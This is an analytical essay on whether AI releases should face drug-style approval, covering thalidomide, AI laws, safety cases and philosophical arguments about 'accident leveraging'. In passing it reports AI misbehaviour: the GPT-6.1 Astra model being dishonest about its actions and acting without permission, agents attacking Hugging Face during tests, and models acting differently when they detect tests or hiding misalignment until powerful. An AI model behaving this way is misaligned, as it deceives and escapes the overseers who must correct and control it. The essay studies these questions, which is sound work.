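A regulator can approve a harmful product or delay a good one. Thalidomide is the best-known warning about approving a harmful one. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, the drug had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, and the worldwide total eventually reached about 10,000.

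Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking thalidomide's American distributor for better evidence and never approved the drug. But the law at the time barely regulated trials, and the distributor had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental, and doctors did not have to keep proper records. The FDA later identified 17 American babies whom the drug had harmed. The distributor called this research, but it was not set up to learn much from the thousands of people it exposed.

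In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, not just that they are safe, and by tightening the rules for trials, including those on consent. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 40 new chemical drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used earlier drug sales to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He found little sign that it had kept many useless drugs off the market. Overall, he estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

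Critics doubted that the law caused the whole fall. New drugs had already become rarer before 1962, and research also became less productive in Britain, which had no comparable law at the time, though the American decline was steeper. Counting new chemicals also gives a slight variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure. Peltzman judged the quality of drugs largely by how well they kept selling, which is a poor guide if patients and doctors can't tell whether a drug works. These objections suggest that the loss was smaller and less certain, but they don't show that delay does no harm.

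Regulators also get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. Everyone could see the children whom thalidomide had injured, but someone who dies while a good drug awaits approval usually never learns that it could have helped. A regulator that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay too long. An AI company has the opposite incentive, because it earns money from an early release while other people bear much of the harm.

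### How much precaution is reasonable?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved that a suspected serious harm is real. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone objects to this, but it doesn't specify how much protection a government should provide. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) contains a much stronger form, under which activities should not go ahead if people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. Drug approval falls between the two, because the company has the burden of proof but the FDA accepts known side effects if the benefits are large enough.

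In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against the strong form, under which nobody may try anything until they know it is safe. He objected that this rule keeps people from learning how to make things safe, because much of that knowledge comes from trying. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing the harms people predict, with resilience, the ability to recover from harms that nobody predicted. In his view, a society that uses its resources to guard against imagined dangers has fewer left to deal with real ones.

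Wildavsky's argument is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, but he had in mind many small trials, so that many people could learn from one person's mistake. A company that updates a chatbot for 500 million people in two days is running a single, very large trial. A phase 1 drug trial fits his argument better. He also relied on society's ability to recover from its errors, so his argument doesn't extend to catastrophes.

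In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which prohibits anything that might cause serious harm, rules out every option. Approving a drug may kill some of the people who take it, and delaying it may kill some who need it, so the principle prohibits both. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives them guidance because they notice the risk that frightens them and overlook the other.

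The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would apply it only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the riskier options could have unacceptable results, and people care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the safe option. It wouldn't block an ordinary drug, because trials provide probabilities and a patient may care a great deal about the gain, but it could block a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophic risks.

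Sunstein's charge doesn't apply to a principle limited to catastrophe, as long as the cautious option isn't catastrophic as well. Scott Aaronson suggests that humanity might need advanced AI to survive some other danger, in which case both options could lead to catastrophe. That is a reasonable objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to six more months of testing, since few dangers are likely to destroy humanity in that time. The principle also has to exclude far-fetched scenarios, or it would forbid almost everything again.

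### Who can stop an AI release?

*Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval based on safety experiments. As of late 2026, neither the EU's rules on general-purpose models nor the main American state laws on advanced AI require such approval.

| Rule or proposal | Who decides on release? | On what evidence? | Who else can stop it? |
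|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-style licence for AI (proposal) | A regulator | Required experiments on the model | Nobody else needs to |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer | Its own tests and risk assessments | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Its own safety plan and reports, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Nobody directly, but the state can seek fines |
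| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Its own safety plan and reports | Nobody directly, but the state can seek fines |
| White House accord | The developer | Internal checks and an outside evaluator | Nobody outside the company |
| OpenAI's own thresholds | OpenAI's leaders | Tests of capabilities and safeguards | A board committee oversees the decision |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Not covered, since they concern training | A written safety case for each training run | Any of several senior managers can veto a run |

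The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission will often act only after people are using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties in the EU and California. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

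Illinois requires large developers to publish a safety plan, and to issue a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as in New York, while California allows 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, as in New York. Victims can't use the law to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

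Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires yearly independent audits. According to the law firm Akerman, the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak plan. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

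Six technology executives signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 under which companies should have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both report that an evaluator had approved their safeguards, even if the examinations were very different.

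OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards to use, but under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation.

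In September 2026 OpenAI followed its own procedures and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest about its actions and pushed ahead on tasks without permission. Altman called the cancellation a normal decision, saying the model would not have served users well. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that its users loved but that endangered other people.

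The US government has shown that it can halt a release without a licensing law. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. But when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable stayed offline for weeks.

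The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls this a licensing system in disguise. It opposes FDA-style review but points out that the FDA at least follows an established process and ties its decisions to specific risks. In the Fable case, the government published neither its evidence nor the standard a model had to meet. This is a good objection to secret and improvised decisions, but a formal licensing law could address much of it by requiring the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

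Several proposals in Congress would give the government a clearer power to suspend AI models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would first require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Neither power is designed for chatbots that harm users one at a time.

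Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework comes closest to the drug model, as it would require federal approval before a company releases a high-risk system. She has not yet introduced it as a bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that a presidential veto or a Senate filibuster could still block such laws.

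### Safety cases and stopping rules

OpenAI has proposed a check that comes before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it called for structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before any developer continues reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

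IT之家 reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

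This would have been an improvement in the summer of 2026, when nobody had to make a written case before restarting the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the managers with a veto all work for the company, whereas the members of a trial's monitoring board usually come from outside. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training after its September pause. According to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it resumed on 1 October, and three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

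A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating the absence of a disaster so far as proof that its models are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds current AI safety cases limited when judged by the standards of established safety engineering. OpenAI calls AI safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

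OpenAI's automatic pause responds to single alarming events. A developer also needs a stopping rule for failures that look minor one at a time. Suppose a company is widening the release of a bill-paying agent and will tolerate one wrong payment in 10,000. At that rate it should expect ten errors in 100,000 payments, so it could promise in advance to stop if it sees 18 or more. If the agent's true error rate is one in 10,000, the chance of a needless stop is about 1.4%. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance of stopping is about 70%, and if it is three times as high, about 99%.

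The company could choose a lower limit, which would catch more bad agents but also stop more good ones. The regulator risks the same two mistakes. The company would have to weigh them openly, before it had a successful product to defend.

### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI badly, partly because of AI's effects on third parties. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, but an AI agent can also harm people who don't use it, and a trial that follows only users will miss that harm. Antibiotics raise a similar problem, because overusing them breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Regulators could require AI trials to count harm to non-users, though the people affected may be hard to find.

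A check just before sale may also come too late, as it would have for the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Drug regulation partly addresses this, because the FDA reviews a company's plans before the first volunteer takes the drug. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment.

Models also change after release, while an approved pill should stay the same. Requiring a new approval for every change would keep a company from quickly repairing a dangerous fault, but requiring none would have let OpenAI get approval for GPT-4o and then release the flattering update without asking. As a compromise, the FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI get advance approval for a defined set of later changes. That would be harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because a small change to its training can affect its answers on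 almost any subject. Carpenter and Ezell also list the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons that approval before release fits AI poorly.

The hardest problem is that there is no accepted measure of whether a model is aligned, whereas researchers testing a heart drug can count deaths. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which drugs cannot do. OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set limits that would block a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

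Supporters of licensing point out that approval makes companies produce evidence because they can't sell anything without it, whereas a rich company can treat a fine as a normal expense. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, AI has no agreed endpoints partly because no regulator has required them. But a regulator that demanded proof before anyone knew how to provide it would in effect be banning the product.

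Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises a stronger version of Peltzman's worry. Delaying a drug harms the patients who need it, but delaying an AI model could slow progress in medicine, security and many other fields at once. Large companies can also pay for lawyers and wait for approval, while start-ups and universities may be unable to. The size of both problems depends on how many models need a licence. If only the few most powerful models needed one, small developers would mostly be unaffected, and people could keep using earlier models during a delay.

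Even without a licensing law, developers could release AI systems in stages, as in a drug trial. They could start with volunteers, publish in advance what they want to find out, and let an outside board halt the expansion to more users. This would not require a perfect definition of the product or a new agency.

### Is restraint pointless if a rival releases anyway?

A developer might object that caution achieves nothing, because a less careful company will release a similar system anyway. OpenAI added a provision to its rules in 2025 that addresses a similar concern. According to AiNews, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm the facts.

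This objection assumes that the rival's release would do all the same harm. Suppose an agent would kill ten people, and there is a 60% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous one to the same users. Withholding the agent still saves four lives in expectation. If the rival would reach different users, withholding it saves all ten. Even if a rival were certain to cause the same harm, that wouldn't excuse the developer, just as a builder who leaves out fire escapes isn't excused because another builder would have done the same.

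A company also can't easily combine this argument with the argument from learning. If a rival will release a similar system anyway, the careful company can learn many of the same lessons by studying the rival's failures, without adding its own. Anthropic, for example, found its break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed an attack. But this depends on rivals publishing what goes wrong.

A more serious version of the objection is that a cautious company will lose customers and staff, and with them its influence over how the industry develops. Suppose two companies can each gain $3 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, but each early release damages trust in AI and costs each company $2 billion. Each company is $1 billion better off releasing early, whatever the other does. But if both release early, each gains $3 billion and loses $4 billion, so both would have been better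 off waiting.

The reasonable response to this problem is a rule that applies to every company, rather than a release by every company. In the example, a penalty of more than $1 billion would make waiting the better choice for both companies, but the Illinois maximum of $3 million would not.

OpenAI now argues for common rules on similar grounds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that its rival Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic says was unrelated to any safety incident.

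Companies would still need a way to check that their rivals were keeping to the limits. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI used internal code to calculate the scores it has published, so its rivals can't verify them.

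## Is a smaller disaster an acceptable price for avoiding a catastrophe?

OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI only after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. If companies and governments won't act until something goes wrong, preventing every small failure could leave them unprepared for a catastrophe. A few philosophers have asked whether a smaller disaster would therefore be useful, and one group has argued that safety measures can be dangerous.

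### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. You should refuse, because she will break a few bones if she falls from where she is, but may die if the chalk helps her climb higher first.

The worry is that AI safety measures work like the chalk. A measure that prevents today's failures lets developers carry on building, so AI is more powerful when it first fails and does more damage. The argument has four premises:

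1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The greater AI's expected power at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
3. You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't.
4. If you expect things to go worse if you do something, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that you shouldn't provide the safety measures. But in a note, Cappelen and colleagues define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think some other definitions would also work. That is more than three times the death toll of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The break-ins of 2026 killed nobody. The argument therefore doesn't directly defend accepting the smaller harms that usually follow a faulty release.

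Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They say it doesn't apply to safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time. They also don't conclude that anyone should welcome a disaster. They think the argument might support policies such as a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware, which would be like persuading the climber to come down.

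### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that having fewer disasters isn't enough, since a longer wait makes the next one worse. Safety would eventually have to be almost perfect, and they doubt that it can be, because every safeguard relies on people, rules or devices that sometimes fail. They compare perfect safety to hitting a bullseye that keeps shrinking, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without aiming at anything. AI could help to improve safety, but the result could be devastating if safety fell behind the danger even briefly.

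These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but only if AI keeps growing more powerful, and they are much weaker reasons to be certain of one within 20 years. Still, a little doubt about the first premise doesn't defeat the argument. If an early failure would kill 20,000 people and a later one 2 million, preventing the early failure is worthwhile only if doing so leaves less than a 1% chance of the later one.

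Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread, but they worry that mitigation may also change when failures happen. Suppose a failure in year 5 would kill 10,000 people and the toll grows tenfold every five years, so that a failure in year 10 would kill 100,000. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the expected toll rises to 505,000. This worry is fair for measures that affect the timing of failures, but many measures don't. Spare hospital beds, for example, would save lives whenever the failure came.

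Holists object to judging a choice by the first failure alone. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack hits the town instead and is 15 times as deadly, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Other holists think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble.

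The holist reply about learning defends safety measures on the grounds that a worse first failure teaches more. A climber who breaks her ankle will rethink her methods, while one who has a minor fall may not. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is almost the reverse, since it claims that small, early failures teach enough to prevent large ones. If OpenAI is right, that is one more reason to accept a small failure, like the climber's fall from four feet.

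Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies to each climb, however many there are. They also doubt that people and organisations can apply lessons quickly enough to keep up with AI. But both answers also cast doubt on the value of an early disaster. If developers can't learn fast enough from a serious failure, they are unlikely to learn fast enough from a milder one, and a worse failure would still follow.

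The second premise is therefore the weakest. Delaying the first failure makes the world worse overall only if an earlier failure would have changed what came next. Suppose again that the death toll grows tenfold every five years, and that AI fails every five years without a safety measure and every ten years with it.

| Year | Deaths without the safety measure | Deaths with the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
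| 5 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 15 | 1 million | 0 |
| 20 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total | 11.11 million | 10.1 million |

The measure makes the first failure ten times as deadly but saves about a million lives. The comparison would reverse if the failure in year 5 made people stop building more powerful AI, because only 10,000 people would then die. The answer therefore depends largely on whether a fairly small disaster would make them stop. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that only a severe first failure would end all such development, because a milder one wouldn't alarm people enough. They call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer to it.

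### Using accidents to win a ban

A second paper, *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers how a disaster might stop AI development. It describes four ways humanity could survive. Extremely powerful AI may prove impossible to build, or humanity may ban it. If people do build it, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

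This calculation explains the appeal of anything that makes a ban more likely. Raising the chance of a ban from 50% to 60% would cut the risk of destruction to 5% and save an expected 100 million of the 8 billion people alive.

A ban would be hard to achieve because people disagree about the danger, powerful AI is profitable, and each developer fears that its rivals will continue. Cappelen and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who said in a 2024 interview that industries had yielded to the needs of the state in the world wars because there was an emergency, whereas with AI there was only "a line on a graph". An accident might convince people of the danger and give governments something obvious to ban.

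To halt AI development, an accident would need to be large enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. AI would have to be the clear cause, and the fault would have to look hard to repair, since otherwise the developer could promise to fix it and carry on. Cappelen and colleagues point to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which injured nobody but damaged the American nuclear industry. The second example is less clear, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactors years earlier as costs rose. Cappelen and colleagues also give cars as a counterexample, since cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them for it.

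Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the danger of preventing accidents with the "Crucial Scenario". A safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and developers build a stronger AI that bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one still saves its victims and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But they recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident, if one happens, leads to a ban.

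The scenario leaves out a less harmful option, which is to save the city and then publish the evidence that an AI tried to destroy it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that a near accident might be enough to bring about a ban.

### Could an accident be both useful and permissible?

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to pursue a ban through a strategy that makes serious accidents much more likely. The victims would suffer real harm for a speculative benefit, because the ban may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary.

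Their practical objections are just as serious. Companies can describe a small accident as a technical fault they know how to repair, while a very large one may come too late for anyone to regain control. There may also be no useful accident in between, because a misaligned AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to take control. Campaigners also need credibility, so it is hard for them to make use of an accident they did nothing to prevent.

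Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using job losses instead. If AI replaced many workers quickly, unions around the world might demand a ban. This strategy could mean supporting faster automation in the short run and opposing policies that cushion its effects, because people whose losses are mild may not protest. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan is ethically dubious, but consider it less objectionable than using accidents, because society generally allows firms to replace workers with machines. But opposing help for unemployed people so that they become angry enough to demand a ban uses their suffering, much as the other strategy uses the suffering of accident victims.

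The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh asks whether caution could lead to a ban without an accident. The precautionary principle may not be enough, because each new AI system adds only a little risk and may bring large benefits. A government that judges systems one at a time may approve them all, even if it would have rejected them as a group. The only hope left then seems to be that an accident will shock people into action.

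But Vredenburgh doubts that allowing such an accident could be both permissible and effective. Suppose a regulator keeps safety rules weak because it wants an accident that will lead to a ban. The regulator intends the harm for its political effect, so it seems to be using the victims as a mere means. If the regulator instead keeps the rules weak to encourage economic growth, a supporter of the doctrine of double effect can say that it isn't using the victims in this way. But then nobody is aiming for an accident of the right size, and humanity's survival depends largely on luck.

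In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never proposed causing accidents. They also deny that their strategy allows accidents in the sense that matters morally. Everyone allows accidents in some sense, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them, but they say the morally important sense applies mainly to people who are ordinarily expected to help and know that they could have prevented the accident. On precaution, they argue that a government should consider how each year's development makes the next year's more likely, and that at some point the risk will grow high enough to require a ban. They don't directly address Vredenburgh's worry about using victims as a means.

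The defence that accident leveraging only responds to events works for a campaigner who drafts a law and waits for the right moment to propose it, but not for a developer or a regulator, who are ordinarily expected to prevent accidents. *AI Survival Stories* also comes close to going beyond this defence when it suggests that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, since licensing prevents more accidents. There are respectable arguments for liability, but someone who chooses it because more people will be hurt is no longer just responding to events.

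### What engineers and politicians learn from a disaster

A disaster could help engineers prevent a worse one, or it could create the political will to restrain AI. Engineers learn most when they can identify the cause, which they can often do after a near miss. Campaigners for a ban need something frightening that the developer can't easily fix. One disaster is unlikely to do both fully, because a clear technical explanation reassures the public that the problem is under control.

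In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the Apollo 1 fire to show what engineers need in order to learn. The fire killed three astronauts in 1967 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable fault in a silver-plated copper wire near a leaking coolant pipe. They also understood how the cabin's pure oxygen and flammable materials had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded.

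Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was the poison. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI did link ChatGPT's flattery to particular changes in its training. An alchemist who noticed that colleagues fell ill only after using one substance could have avoided it without understanding chemistry. But that knowledge would have helped little with new substances, and a far more powerful AI may fail in new ways. If engineers don't know enough to learn from a disaster, a larger one won't give them the knowledge they lack.

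### Would a disaster change policy?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to hoping for disasters at all, even if one might create the political will for a ban. They consider it callous to wish for what they are trying to prevent, and think the hope distracts from persuading people. People also need to understand the danger beforehand, or they won't recognise a disaster as a warning.

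Suppose an AI system that sets drug doses in 300 hospitals starts setting fatal ones. Each hospital has only a few deaths, and its staff may first blame a nurse, a software update or a bad batch of medicine. Investigators might take months to find the common cause. By then, many families would have accepted another explanation and most journalists would have moved on. Thousands of people could die with few people seeing the deaths as a warning about AI.

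A disaster can produce a useful ban only if it happens in time, attracts attention quickly and surprises people enough to change their minds. They then have to blame AI and respond by restricting it. If each of these five conditions independently had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only about 17%. A suitable law also has to be ready, and governments have to keep enforcing it after the fear has faded.

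The disasters people most often imagine are unlikely to meet these conditions. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, scientists might be unable to prove it, as they are still arguing about the origin of Covid-19. An attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but governments might respond by buying more AI to defend the grid. A shocking military use of AI could make rival armies want the same weapon. A disaster could even make a catastrophe more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) warned that disasters which raise the risk of war may speed up the race between nations to build AGI.

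Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a smaller disaster would involve the kind of AI people most need to be warned about. They think an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so a visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Developers could then blame the system's weakness. If a terrorist had tricked a model into helping, for example, developers could say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

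This objection is strong against the hope that a disaster will make people understand superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but weaker against the hope that a disaster will lead to better regulation. A government that creates a licensing agency after a disaster involving a weak system could later use it to stop a dangerous one, but only if the law gives the agency power over future models as well as the one that failed.

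Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Covid-19 didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible. But the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban if people in government were already prepared, though the example also shows that frightened governments can choose badly.

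In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that warnings about AI had so far met with roughly a collective shrug. The response to the incidents of 2026 was stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted costly pauses, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and members of Congress made several proposals. No one had to die for this to happen, which is evidence against the claim that only a mass-casualty disaster can make developers change course.

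This episode is weaker evidence that warnings lead to lasting restraint, because OpenAI soon resumed training and the White House accord is only voluntary. Supporters of accident leveraging could say the incidents were too small, and critics could say even a larger one would lead only to voluntary promises. Both explanations fit what has happened so far.

### Failing on purpose

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues against causing AI failures deliberately, as someone might be tempted to do if real accidents are unreliable. He compares such failures to inoculation. A vaccine contains a weak or partial form of a germ, which helps the body resist the real one. A small AI failure could similarly make people worry less about the next one, because they would see that they had survived.

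It is hard to predict whether a particular failure would alarm people or reassure them. Three Mile Island frightened Americans although nobody was hurt, whereas people have grown used to data breaches. People seem more likely to get used to failures that are frequent and limited, which are the kind that someone cautiously planning a deliberate failure would choose. A larger failure would be less likely to reassure people, but it would also cause more deaths.

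Campaigners who caused a disaster might also be found out, which would give the public good reason to distrust every later warning. *AI Survival Stories* mentions that a fake accident might also lead to a ban. Faking one would harm fewer people directly, but it would carry the same risk of discovery and deprive voters of the chance to judge the real evidence.

Researchers can still deliberately make an AI fail in a closed test and say publicly that they did, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 80 flawed training tasks. Such a test may frighten people less than a real attack, and sceptics can dismiss it as artificial. But researchers can repeat it, critics can check the set-up, and nobody outside the test has to be harmed.

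### When enough is at stake

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. On a strict view, you may not kill an innocent person, however many others that would save. Threshold deontologists accept this rule in most cases but think it may be broken when enough is at stake. They might forbid killing one person to save five but permit it to save a million.

Threshold deontology fits many people's reactions better than consequentialism or strict deontology does. A consequentialist would kill one innocent person to save two if there were no other bad effects, while a strict deontologist would let everyone on Earth die to avoid killing one. A threshold deontologist could reasonably choose 10,000 deaths over human extinction if those really were the only options.

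Critics such as the legal philosopher Larry Alexander consider any particular threshold arbitrary. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 lives. You may not kill someone to save 999 people, but you may if one more person is in danger. The addition of that one person makes the killing permissible, even though saving one person could never have justified it alone.

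A threshold deontologist can reply that many useful distinctions have vague edges. No exact day separates childhood from adulthood, but a five-year-old is clearly a child. The threshold can also depend on how serious the wrong is, so killing 10,000 people takes more to justify than killing one. This reply is good enough when the stakes and the results are clear, as they usually are in philosophers' examples, but they are not clear for AI.

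Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that a disaster killing 10,000 people has a 5% chance of producing a ban that halves this risk. The disaster then lowers the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point, which saves an expected 20 million lives, or 2,000 for each person killed. A threshold deontologist who requires 1,000 lives saved for each person killed, and who counts expected lives, would find the disaster acceptable.

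But the disaster would certainly kill 10,000 people, and it has only a 1 in 400 chance of averting a catastrophe. The result also depends on leaving out other harm the disaster could do. If it had a 5% chance of starting an arms race that raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15%, the whole expected gain would disappear. Nobody knows which of the two effects is more likely.

Using expected lives in this way removes most of the protection that moral rules are supposed to provide. Because extinction would be an enormous loss, a tiny reduction in its probability can seem to justify almost anything. Counting future generations makes this problem worse. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley observe that a prominent argument from the interests of future people implies that we should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if doing so requires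 extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't use this argument to guide catastrophe policy, and base the case for prevention on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

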